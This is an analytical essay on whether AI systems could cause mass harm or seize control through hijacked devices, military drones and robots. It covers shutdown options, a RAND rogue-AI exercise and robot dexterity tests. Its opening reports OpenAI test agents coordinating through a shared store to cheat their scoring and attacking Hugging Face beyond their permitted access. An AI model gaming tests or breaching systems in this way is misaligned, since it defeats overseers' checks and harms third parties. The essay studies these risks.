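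OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But faults in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. One found it could leave messages in a software store that the agents shared. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board in total, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

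The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. They posted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. In one case, a shared file vanished and the agent responsible for it did not respond. Another agent tested a backup copy, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when no agent vetoed it. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

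They also changed their plans quickly. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the work on Hugging Face. Then one of them found a way to read files on the company's servers, and within hours the share rose above 90%. A few agents coordinated the attack by assigning others to separate parts of it.

This went well beyond a broadcast, because the agents took different roles and adjusted a good deal as they worked. But they had little practice against an opponent. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, some of them waited for access to return. They also coordinated badly at times. One allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky proposal and then went ahead. By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found the general method they wanted for fooling the scorer. They did not need one, because OpenAI was not running the check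 they were trying to evade. METR's account is also limited, because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, even though they found that those systems were often unreliable.

The attack is strong evidence that AI systems can divide up the work of breaking into computers, which is also the first step in hijacking devices. If hundreds of agents each looked for flaws in a different manufacturer's servers, having many manufacturers would protect devices less than it does against human criminals.

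It is much weaker evidence that AI could direct machines in the field. About 95% of the agents were copies of the same model, which probably helped them understand each other's cryptic messages. They ran on OpenAI's computers and exchanged short texts that could often wait for minutes or hours. An agent that crashed during an experiment had little effect on the others, whereas a robot that falls into a ditch stays there and blocks the path. Military drone swarms are a better test, because machines facing human opponents would have to exchange positions and orders within seconds, often over unreliable radio links.

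### Pulling the plug

Unplugging a hijacked device works if the owner knows something is wrong with it. Most owners of infected TV boxes don't know, because the box still plays films. Even a restart may not help for long. It cleared Mirai from a device's memory, but the botnet could reinfect the device within minutes unless the owner changed the password.

The authorities therefore usually target the controller. In the March 2026 operation, they seized internet domains and servers that the four botnets used, which left the devices infected but unable to receive orders. But operators can rebuild. Digital Watch's *Android botnet Kimwolf infects nearly two million smart devices* reported that Kimwolf's control servers had gone down several times and come back. Its operators then began using addresses recorded on a blockchain, a database with copies on many computers, so that no single company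 could delete them. Repairing the flaws that let Kimwolf spread did more damage to the botnet. Krebs on Security reports that dozens of proxy services fixed their networks and that the botnet broke into much smaller pieces.

All this took months, whereas a command that makes cars swerve would do its damage in minutes. Cutting the network also would not stop devices that had already stored their orders. It works best when the devices have to be adjusted as events unfold, because that depends on a constant flow of reports and new commands. Governing a hostile population would require such adjustment for years, so the possibility of unplugging machines is a good reason to doubt a takeover but a poor reason to doubt mass harm, which may need only one command.

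Someone could also switch off the AI that gives the orders, but only after noticing what it is doing. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had noticed an earlier problem on 4 July, when agents sent so much traffic to the shared software store that it broke down. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the security flaw behind the problem and replaced the store, which erased the messages agents had left there. It let testing resume on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had found ways to communicate.

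The attack shrank mainly because many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why they stopped. All eleven of the most important coordinators were gone by then, and activity on the board fell sharply. Switching off an AI can evidently work when every copy runs on one company's computers, though this shutdown may have been an accident.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

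A government facing hijacked machines would have to decide what to switch off without knowing much about the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players faced that decision as senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the American president. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

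Each session lasted two hours. In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The second half is set a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents. The agents are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody understands why.

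In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected, but they thought the government's ability to do this was poor. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them abroad, that make and operate the machines. A hijacked machine might also ignore an off command, so some players wanted physical switches built in.

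The players' other choices depended on who had attacked. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that would call for military moves around Taiwan. Against a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so uncertainty about the attacker might delay the cooperation that a worldwide shutdown would need. In two runs they also discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

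The exercise shows what the players felt they lacked, but it cannot show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote both the attack and the AI's spread into the scenario. Not all the players were experienced decision-makers. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. One run had only one official among its twelve players. Still, the players' main complaint is plausible however likely an attack is, because private owners hold most of these machines and manufacturers control many of them through their servers.

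### What a shutdown would cost

A maker can often act on its own fleet faster than a government could. DJI sent automatic updates to its vacuums on 8 and 10 February 2026, as Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* (2026) reports, but the first fixes left gaps. According to Malwarebytes, a spokesperson said the flaw had been fixed about half an hour before Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to him.

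The update channel is the defenders' best tool, but it is also the one an attacker would most like to control, and whoever holds it may be able to lock the other side out. An off switch for a whole fleet carries a similar risk, because an attacker who captured it could stop every machine at once. Players in two of RAND's runs raised security and civil rights concerns about such switches.

A badly planned shutdown could cause the harm an attacker intended. If a carmaker responded to a hack by stopping all its cars at rush hour, it could cause gridlock. It would be safer to let each car finish its journey and then prevent it from restarting, if the carmaker still had enough control to do so.

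The CrowdStrike failure gives some idea of the cost of losing even a small share of computers for a few days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. Many of the computers could not start properly to receive a repair over the network, so technicians had to fix them one by one.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers far more drastic measures: shutting down the global internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, and using specialised AI tools against the rogue system. AI models already run in several data centres at once. A Vox article on Vermeer's work explains that a rogue AI could copy itself to every server it could reach, and that stopping it might then require shutting down large parts of the internet.

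In January 2011, Egypt's government disconnected almost all of the country's internet for five days, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at about $90 million. Egypt could do this because a few companies carried nearly all the traffic. The global internet consists of more than 70,000 separately managed networks, and no government can order all of them to disconnect. Payments, hospitals and food deliveries also depend on the internet far more than they did in Egypt in 2011, so a long global shutdown could itself cause mass harm. An electromagnetic pulse would be harder to recover from, because it could destroy the equipment needed for repairs.

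These harms would make any government hesitate, especially early on, when a shutdown would help most but the evidence for it would be weakest. Few presidents would cut off the country's payments and phones after 26 deaths with no known culprit. But in one run of the RAND exercise, players warned that if they waited a week, the AI would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network, which they needed to organise a response.

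## Military drones and other autonomous weapons

Armed drones are designed to kill, so they lack the main weakness of hijacked cars and heaters. The sceptic's third premise is that they still depend on human crews, as the large military drones Munroe discussed did in 2012. The Russia-Ukraine war now offers much better evidence on this premise, because both armies use small, cheap drones by the million.

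Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September that drones carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, write that drones cause 75–85% of front-line casualties. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry explosives. A pilot watches video from the drone's camera through goggles and flies the drone into the target.

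According to the Australian Army Research Centre, more than 500 Ukrainian companies built 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. For 2026, Horowitz and colleagues expect five to six million drones of all kinds, and ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026) estimates seven million. Russian figures are much less certain. The figure in MiGFlug's *Russia to Produce 7 Million FPV Drones in 2026* is hard to reconcile with the claim by Ukraine's commander-in-chief, reported by ArmyInform, that his side has three FPV drones for every two Russian ones.

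### From the factory to the launch site

Software now does part of the flying, but people still do nearly all the work before take-off. The table uses an ordinary Ukrainian FPV drone as an example.

| Step | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making the parts | Factory workers and their machines, in Ukraine, China and elsewhere |
| Assembly | People, often in small workshops |
| Transport to the front | Drivers, and some ground robots under remote control |
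| Charging the battery | The drone crew |
| Attaching and arming the explosive | The drone crew |
| Launch | The drone crew |
| Navigation | A pilot, with help from software on some drones |
| Choosing the target | A person, except on a few experimental drones |
| Final approach | A pilot, or software on a growing number of drones |

An FPV drone destroys itself when it hits something, so a crew has to prepare a new one for every attack. Science at Risk's *The FPV war* describes an arming safety pin that comes out only when the crew has taken cover and the drone is leaving, a precaution crews learned from accidents. A team can use dozens of drones on a busy day, according to StrategyPage's *Morale*, and bringing up more is the most dangerous job because anyone in the open is a target.

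About 80,000 people work in Ukraine's drone programme, including 25,000 to 40,000 active combat pilots, according to estimates in Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. That is two or three people per pilot, including the pilot but not factory workers. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told DroneXL (2026) that his unit has 15 interlocking functions, including jamming, surveillance and making explosives. For one pilot to make a kill, he said, "a whole machine must work behind him". Older, larger drones need far more people, up to 150–200 per aircraft according to RUSI, a British defence research institute.

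Ground robots have begun to replace soldiers as well. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don't have infantry’* that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front, with drones, robots, sensors and mines doing much of what infantry used to do. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says that one robot with a heavy machine gun held a position for 45 days. This matters for a takeover because an exploding drone can't hold territory. But a human controlled the robot remotely, and it needed maintenance and ammunition about every two days.

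### Jamming and the final approach

Jamming is the main reason both armies want software to do more of the flying. A jammer drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. The link can also fail without jamming, when the drone drops behind trees or a hill just before it strikes. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian FPV team until early 2025, calculated that 43% of its flights hit their target. The figure fell to 20–30% when he included missions the team had to refuse because of jamming, weather or technical faults.

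Automatic final guidance addresses this problem. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it across video frames and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. Litnarovych reports that this guidance covers the last several hundred metres. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the American research institute CSIS, found that software could recognise targets in combat at about a kilometre on average, up from 300 metres.

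CSIS also estimated that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the underlying figures, in which the success rate rises from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a crew needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Jajcay's team did better than 10–20% without such software, so the gain may be smaller for a good crew.

Automatic guidance has spread quickly since then. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025. In spring 2026 Ukraine also began using it on larger winged drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres from the front. Neither army publishes what share of its drones have automatic guidance. Resilience Media mentions a Pentagon contract for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, enough for less than 1% of a year's FPV production,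 but other companies also supply such equipment.

Many units have chosen a simpler answer to jamming. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it, which carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. These drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Automatic guidance weakens the sceptic's premise by making the pilot less necessary, but cables strengthen it by physically connecting each drone to its pilot's equipment. A hijacker would have to take over that equipment, since the drone doesn't receive commands by radio.

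### Software that selects targets

A drone with automatic final guidance flies itself to a target that a person has already selected, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. ISW, an American institute that tracks the war, described Russian drones of this kind in June 2025. Israel's Harpy does meet the definition, because since the 1990s it has been able to search an area for radar transmitters and attack one without further orders. Identifying a radar by its transmissions is easier than telling a military truck from a bus, as a cheap drone with a camera has to do.

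Russia appears to have crossed this line with cameras too. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which The New York Times first reported. Wreckage from this and similar drones contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where software picked the final target. The software had apparently been trained to recognise propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get around a building and missed its target.

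The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drone, but that would also be true of a simple drone flying to fixed coordinates. The code on its computer is stronger evidence of autonomy. Ukrainian experts said the code listed the kinds of objects the drone should recognise and attack. If they read it correctly, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon, though its choice of target was limited because a person had chosen the petrol station.

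The strike also bears on an earlier disagreement. In April 2026, Bondar judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that another Russian drone, the V2U, was probably already finding and selecting targets by itself. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on more than a dozen interviews, concluded that no such weapon existed. But one interviewee, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard, said that both sides had the capability and seldom used it.

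After Zaporizhzhia, it is hard to deny that such weapons exist, but the interviewees' complaints about reliability are still valid. A Ukrainian drone officer told Euromaidan Press that AI regularly missed Russian tanks that human pilots could see. Snow can cause errors in software whose training data included too little of it. After Ukrainian drones struck Russian air bases in June 2025, Russia put tyres and new coats of paint on its aircraft to make them harder for software to recognise. Better cameras and computers would help, but they add weight and cost to drones that their owners expect to lose.

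Engineers in Sweden gave a clearer demonstration in January 2026. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the software. A small computer on the drone detects objects it has been trained to recognise and estimates their positions, usually to within one or two metres after several sightings. It then scores each object and steers the drone towards the one with the highest score. If that target disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and continues searching.

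In the test near Karlskoga, the software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable object it had found, and the drone flew there and dropped an explosive. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), people had set the limits of the mission and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by but never took over. The drone also relied on a map that people had drawn, according to the headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). The drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but people decided where it could strike and what counted as valuable.

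Planning a campaign, unlike selecting a target, means deciding whether to attack roads, depots or airports, in what order, and what to do when the enemy adapts. Ukrainian officers use Palantir's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), but the small computer on a Molniya drone does neither. A hostile AI would have to plan the campaign elsewhere and get its orders to the drones.

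Autonomy makes that last step harder in one respect. A drone without an antenna cannot receive new orders after launch, whether from its owner or a hijacker. The hijacker would have to change its software beforehand, a danger similar to that of remote updates to cars and computers. Scaleout advertises a system that can send new recognition software to whole swarms without manual work. An attacker who controlled such a system could change what the drones attacked while their crews kept loading and launching them as usual.

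### How many drones one person can direct

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their movements, so one person can direct them all. Most small drones in Ukraine instead have one operator each, according to RUSI and Resilience Media.

Recent swarms are still small. In a live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, one operator directed three drones to three targets, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. The software handled navigation, formation and guidance, while the operator set the objectives and authorised the strikes. In combat, a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. The targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight each way, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Software flies the route, and the pilot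 connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. This saves pilots a lot of time, but someone still has to load each drone.

Much larger groups have operated outside combat. In a 2021 exercise run by the American military research agency DARPA, one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots. In drone shows, one computer has controlled more than 10,000 drones at once, but these follow routes that people planned in advance, and no opponent jams them or shoots them down.

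Russian companies have promised more than they have delivered. In 2021 the manufacturer Kronshtadt presented a large drone that would command up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no evidence that Russia had ever used such a swarm, and Ukrainian soldiers she consulted had seen none. The V2U does seem to fly in coordinated groups, using visual markings instead of radio. But this coordination is far simpler than the exchange of reports and orders that a war against humanity would require.

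Large attacks do not need a swarm, since each drone could follow its own stored route. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Ukraine sent almost 800 drones against Russian targets in one attack in August 2026, and mentions a reported plan to close Moscow's airports with about 1,000 autonomous drones a night. Hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate on one battlefield within a few years, according to *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026).

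### An attack without crews

A rough calculation shows how much the crews matter. Suppose an AI took control of a large force of FPV drones, and every human crew stopped work at that moment. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. **Stock.** The force owns 375,000 drones, a month of Ukrainian production at the 2025 rate.
2. **Readiness.** Only 20,000 of them are charged, armed and in a place from which they can take off. This supposes 30,000 pilots, a third of them on duty, with two ready drones each. The number of pilots lies within the Kyiv Post's range, and the rest is a guess.
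3. **Flight time.** Each drone flies once, for 20 minutes.
4. **Control.** The AI can command every ready drone and needs no pilots. This is generous to the AI, because the drones come from hundreds of companies and many of them fly on cables.
5. **Resupply.** Nobody unpacks, charges or arms any more drones.

The length of the attack is the number of ready drones times the flight time, divided by the number in the air at once. For comparison, Ukraine uses more than 200,000 FPV drones a month, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, or about 6,700 a day. If each flies for 20 minutes, an average of only about 93 are in the air at once.

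| Drones in the air at once | How long 20,000 ready drones would last |
|---|---|
| 93 (Ukraine's average) | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 20,000 | 20 minutes |

If crews were operating the drones, the whole stock would last eight weeks at Ukraine's present rate of use, and factories would replace drones faster than the army used them. About 95% of the stock would stay in its boxes without crews. The estimate for the slowest of these attacks may also overstate what the AI could do, because a drone waiting for orders with its receiver on slowly drains its battery.

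The attack could still kill many people. At the success rates Breaking Defense reported, 20,000 drones would score 2,000 to 4,000 hits without automatic guidance and 14,000 to 16,000 with it. Most of the victims would be soldiers, because the drones have a short range and start near the front. The same drones could do far more harm to civilians if they started near a large city.

The result depends most on the second assumption, and armies could change that without any advance in AI. Some already launch drones by remote control from containers. If 100,000 of the drones were stored charged and armed in such containers, an AI could keep 1,000 in the air for 33 hours. People would still have to fill the containers, but they would have done so before the AI turned hostile.

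The sceptic is therefore right that today's drones could not fight a long war without people. But this dependence on people gives much less protection against mass harm, which may require only the drones that crews have already prepared.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

The seven-minute film *Slaughterbots* (2017) depicts mass killing by drones far smaller than these. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute to support a ban on autonomous weapons. In the film, a salesman presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries three grams of explosive, enough to penetrate a skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students.

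In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (IEEE Spectrum, December 2017), Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military technology, accepted that the technology was largely real but thought the story depended on four further assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that they would fail to keep the drones from terrorists, that nobody would find an effective defence, and that the terrorists could carry out large, coordinated attacks. He considered these assumptions doubtful at best and expected armies to develop defences, as they had against earlier weapons.

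Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 with *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"*. They argued mainly that small autonomous drones are potential weapons of mass destruction, because a few people can launch as many as they can obtain if nobody has to supervise each one. They also doubted that anyone had a defence ready to protect the public against large numbers of them.

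The wars since then support what Russell and colleagues said about production. Two governments now make small explosive drones by the million. They build them mainly to attack soldiers and vehicles, but in 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity in Kherson province, where their drone pilots hunted civilians.

The evidence on defences against drones is mixed. Scharre was right that defenders would adapt. Jamming worked well enough to change how both armies build drones, and Horowitz and colleagues describe nets over Ukrainian supply roads and convoys that move at night or in bad weather. Ukraine now shoots down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, but Russia is responding by spending $12 billion on more of them. Drones still cause most front-line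 casualties, even though soldiers expect them, and few cities at peace have nets or jammers.

Scharre's doubts about scale have held up better so far. Armed groups in several countries have used explosive drones, but none has launched anything like the attacks in the film. Russell and colleagues were right that autonomy can remove the need for a pilot, as the Molniya seems to show, but people still have to charge batteries and attach explosives. The number of weapons a small group can launch therefore still depends on how much of this work its members can do beforehand.

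Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, shows what such preparation can achieve. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in wooden cabins on lorries. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the drones struck bombers thousands of kilometres from the front. Preparation took about 18 months, and each drone had its own pilot. But the lorry drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying.

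## What robots can do with their hands

Drone crews charge batteries and attach explosives by hand, so robots with good enough hands could replace them. The sceptic's fourth premise is that robots lack the necessary dexterity. The evidence for this was overwhelming in 2015, when the world's best humanoid robots struggled with doors and stairs. It is weaker now that a robot can make a bed in a home it has not been in before.

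### Why handling is harder than walking

To pick up a glass, a robot has to squeeze hard enough to hold it but not so hard that it breaks. Friction holds the glass up, and the most friction each finger can supply is its squeezing force multiplied by the coefficient of friction, which depends on the two surfaces. A 300-gram glass weighs about three newtons. If two fingers hold it and the coefficient is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least three newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each has to press with more than seven newtons. A robot can estimate the force needed only roughly from a camera image.

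People manage this largely by touch. Nerve endings in the fingertips pick up the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, and the hand tightens within about a tenth of a second. A robot without that signal may not detect the slip until the glass is falling.

Objects also vary widely. A crumpled towel can take countless shapes, and every home has different furniture. The American company Physical Intelligence said in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is coping with new places and objects, ahead of agility and dexterity in a narrower sense. When something goes wrong, the robot often faces a task nobody planned for, such as finding a screw that has rolled under a cupboard.

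Walking depends mostly on the robot's own body and the floor, which engineers can simulate well. The Californian company Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that it trained the lowest layer of its humanoid's software, which keeps the robot balanced, entirely in simulation. It used more than 200,000 parallel environments, then transferred the result directly to real robots. Handling objects is harder to learn this way because, as *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out, simulators cannot fully reproduce what happens when surfaces touch.

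In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People therefore find it easier to pick up a cup than to multiply 82 by 17, although picking up the cup is the more complicated problem.

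The paradox is a reason not to assume that a brilliant AI would also have capable hands. But it describes how AI has developed so far, and that could change. Computers were also poor at recognising speech and pictures for decades, until machine learning on large collections of examples made them good at both. Robot makers are betting that the same method will work for hands.

### The robots of 2015

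For years, the DARPA Robotics Challenge was strong evidence for sceptics. In the final in June 2015, robots had to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble and climb stairs. Human operators guided them over a deliberately unreliable radio link. The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took almost 45 minutes and covered part of the course on wheels built into its knees, and many of the others fell over.

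Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* recommended the footage to anyone worried about robot armies, and advised people chased by a two-legged robot to go into a room and close the door. A closed door became less reliable protection in 2018, when the American company Boston Dynamics showed a four-legged robot using its arm to open a door and hold it for another robot.

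### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuums and built humanoid robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for many years. In September 2025 he argued that the current method of training humanoids will fail. He has a commercial interest in this view because his present company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but his argument does not depend on that interest.

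In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from huge amounts of data, but only after people had worked out how to capture what mattered. Telephone engineers knew which parts of a voice a listener needs, cameras preserve the layout of a scene, and writing preserves language. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Figure and Tesla were training their robots mainly on videos of people at work, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

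He supports this with research on the human hand, which has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need far better touch sensing than anyone has built. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual work within decades.

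A common reply is that other sensors can make up for a robot's poor sense of touch. Clara Collier described this argument while moderating *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. A self-driving car's camera is worse than a human eye in some ways, but the car also has radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Similarly, a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared ones.

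Robot makers have begun to do something like this. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that the company's current robot, Figure 03, has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that detect a force as small as the weight of three grams. The Swedish experiment is also somewhat encouraging for robot makers, because the woman did light the match. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the effort in her muscles, so she had more feedback than most robots get. But the result suggests that poor touch may make a hand slow and clumsy without making it useless.

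Extra sensors only partly resolve Brooks's objection. They measure the object a robot is holding now, but the videos it learned from contain no record of force, so someone still has to collect touch data, either from robots at work or from people wearing special equipment. In one attempt at MIT that Brooks describes, a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what it touches. Such data can therefore be collected, though so far on a tiny scale compared with video.

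### The tests of 2026

Figure tested its Figure 03 robots, running new control software called Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% when they used a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

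*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), reports that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task. A towel had to be folded and in its basket, and the pillows and the corners of the duvet had to lie flat in the top third of the bed. Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, but Figure had gathered no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots.

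The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports 237 successes in 420 trials (*Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026). With that many trials, the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Figure ran the test itself, but its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage from the homes.

The choice of chores matters more than the number of trials. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who noted a year earlier that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force, no sense of touch and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Handling toys and duvets is similarly undemanding. Figure's test is therefore strong evidence that robots can cope with new places and objects, but weak evidence against Brooks's claims about touch.

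*X2Real* (2026) tests four general-purpose control models, including one from its own developers, on tasks that depend more on contact, though only in simulation. The models often got partway through plugging in a charger, placing a ring on a rod or driving a screw, but they almost never succeeded. All four did worse when conditions differed from those in training. Simulators handle contact imperfectly, so real robots might do somewhat better or worse.

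Robots do much better when people arrange the surroundings for them. According to Salvador, an earlier Figure robot at BMW's factory in South Carolina moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. It repeated one narrow job behind safety barriers.

### How small errors add up

A robot that completes a long task only 56% of the time may still rarely fumble an object, because small error rates compound over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and one failure ruins the job, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. A robot that put away each of 14 toys with 96% reliability would clear the whole room only 56% of the time.

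| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot running Helix 02, Figure's previous software, once unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions, according to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*. One successful run doesn't show how often the robot would succeed. To complete all 61 actions half the time without correcting any mistakes, a robot would have to get each action right 98.9% of the time.

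Gaining the last fraction of a per cent of reliability can take years. Lee recalls that Waymo's driving software handled 99% of situations correctly a decade ago, and that nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

Recovering from errors offers a quicker way to improve. Let c be the share of failed steps that the robot notices and can still put right, and suppose it gets one more try at each. Its chance of getting through a step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × c × p. For a 100-step job with 99% reliability per try, this makes a large difference:

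| Failures the robot can retry | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
| All | 99% |

A robot that recovers from nine slips in ten therefore does as well as one that slips a tenth as often but never recovers. According to 腾讯科技, Figure's robots already recover from some bad grasps by stepping back, changing their stance or walking round to the other side of the bed. The 56% includes the benefit of these recoveries.

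Retrying works well when a robot drops a towel, because the towel is undamaged, but it cannot reverse the damage when a robot breaks a glass or detonates an explosive. Retrying also fails when the cause of the error persists, as when a robot cannot see a transparent object and misses it every time.

### Bodies or software

Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds humanoids back. Cotra leans towards blaming the software that controls them, which she thinks was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. Lee thinks today's robot bodies are far from good enough. He points out that the human hand has many touch sensors, moves precisely and bends in many independent ways. He also doubts that the machines are durable enough. Brooks agrees with him about hands, arguing that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. Most robot hands are still two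 parallel fingers that open and close, much as they were in the 1960s.

Remote control is one way to tell the two explanations apart. If a person can do a job by steering a robot, the robot's body must be good enough for it. 爱范儿 reports that remote operators in virtual-reality headsets take over nearly all the complicated tasks for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid from 1X, such as loading a dishwasher or folding a jumper. In these cases the operators make up for the limits of the robot's own software.

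Chen and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. Their benchmark includes 18 real-world tasks for two-armed robots, some of which need fine alignment. To create training data, four operators guided the robots through each task 100 times by moving a second pair of arms, which the robots copied. The researchers checked that each recording showed the completed task. The hardware could evidently do all 18 tasks, so when a model fails at one, the cause is probably its software. But the researchers presumably chose tasks that the arms could do, and Holson notes that remote operators get little sense of force. The recordings are therefore weak evidence about tasks that people do mainly by feel.

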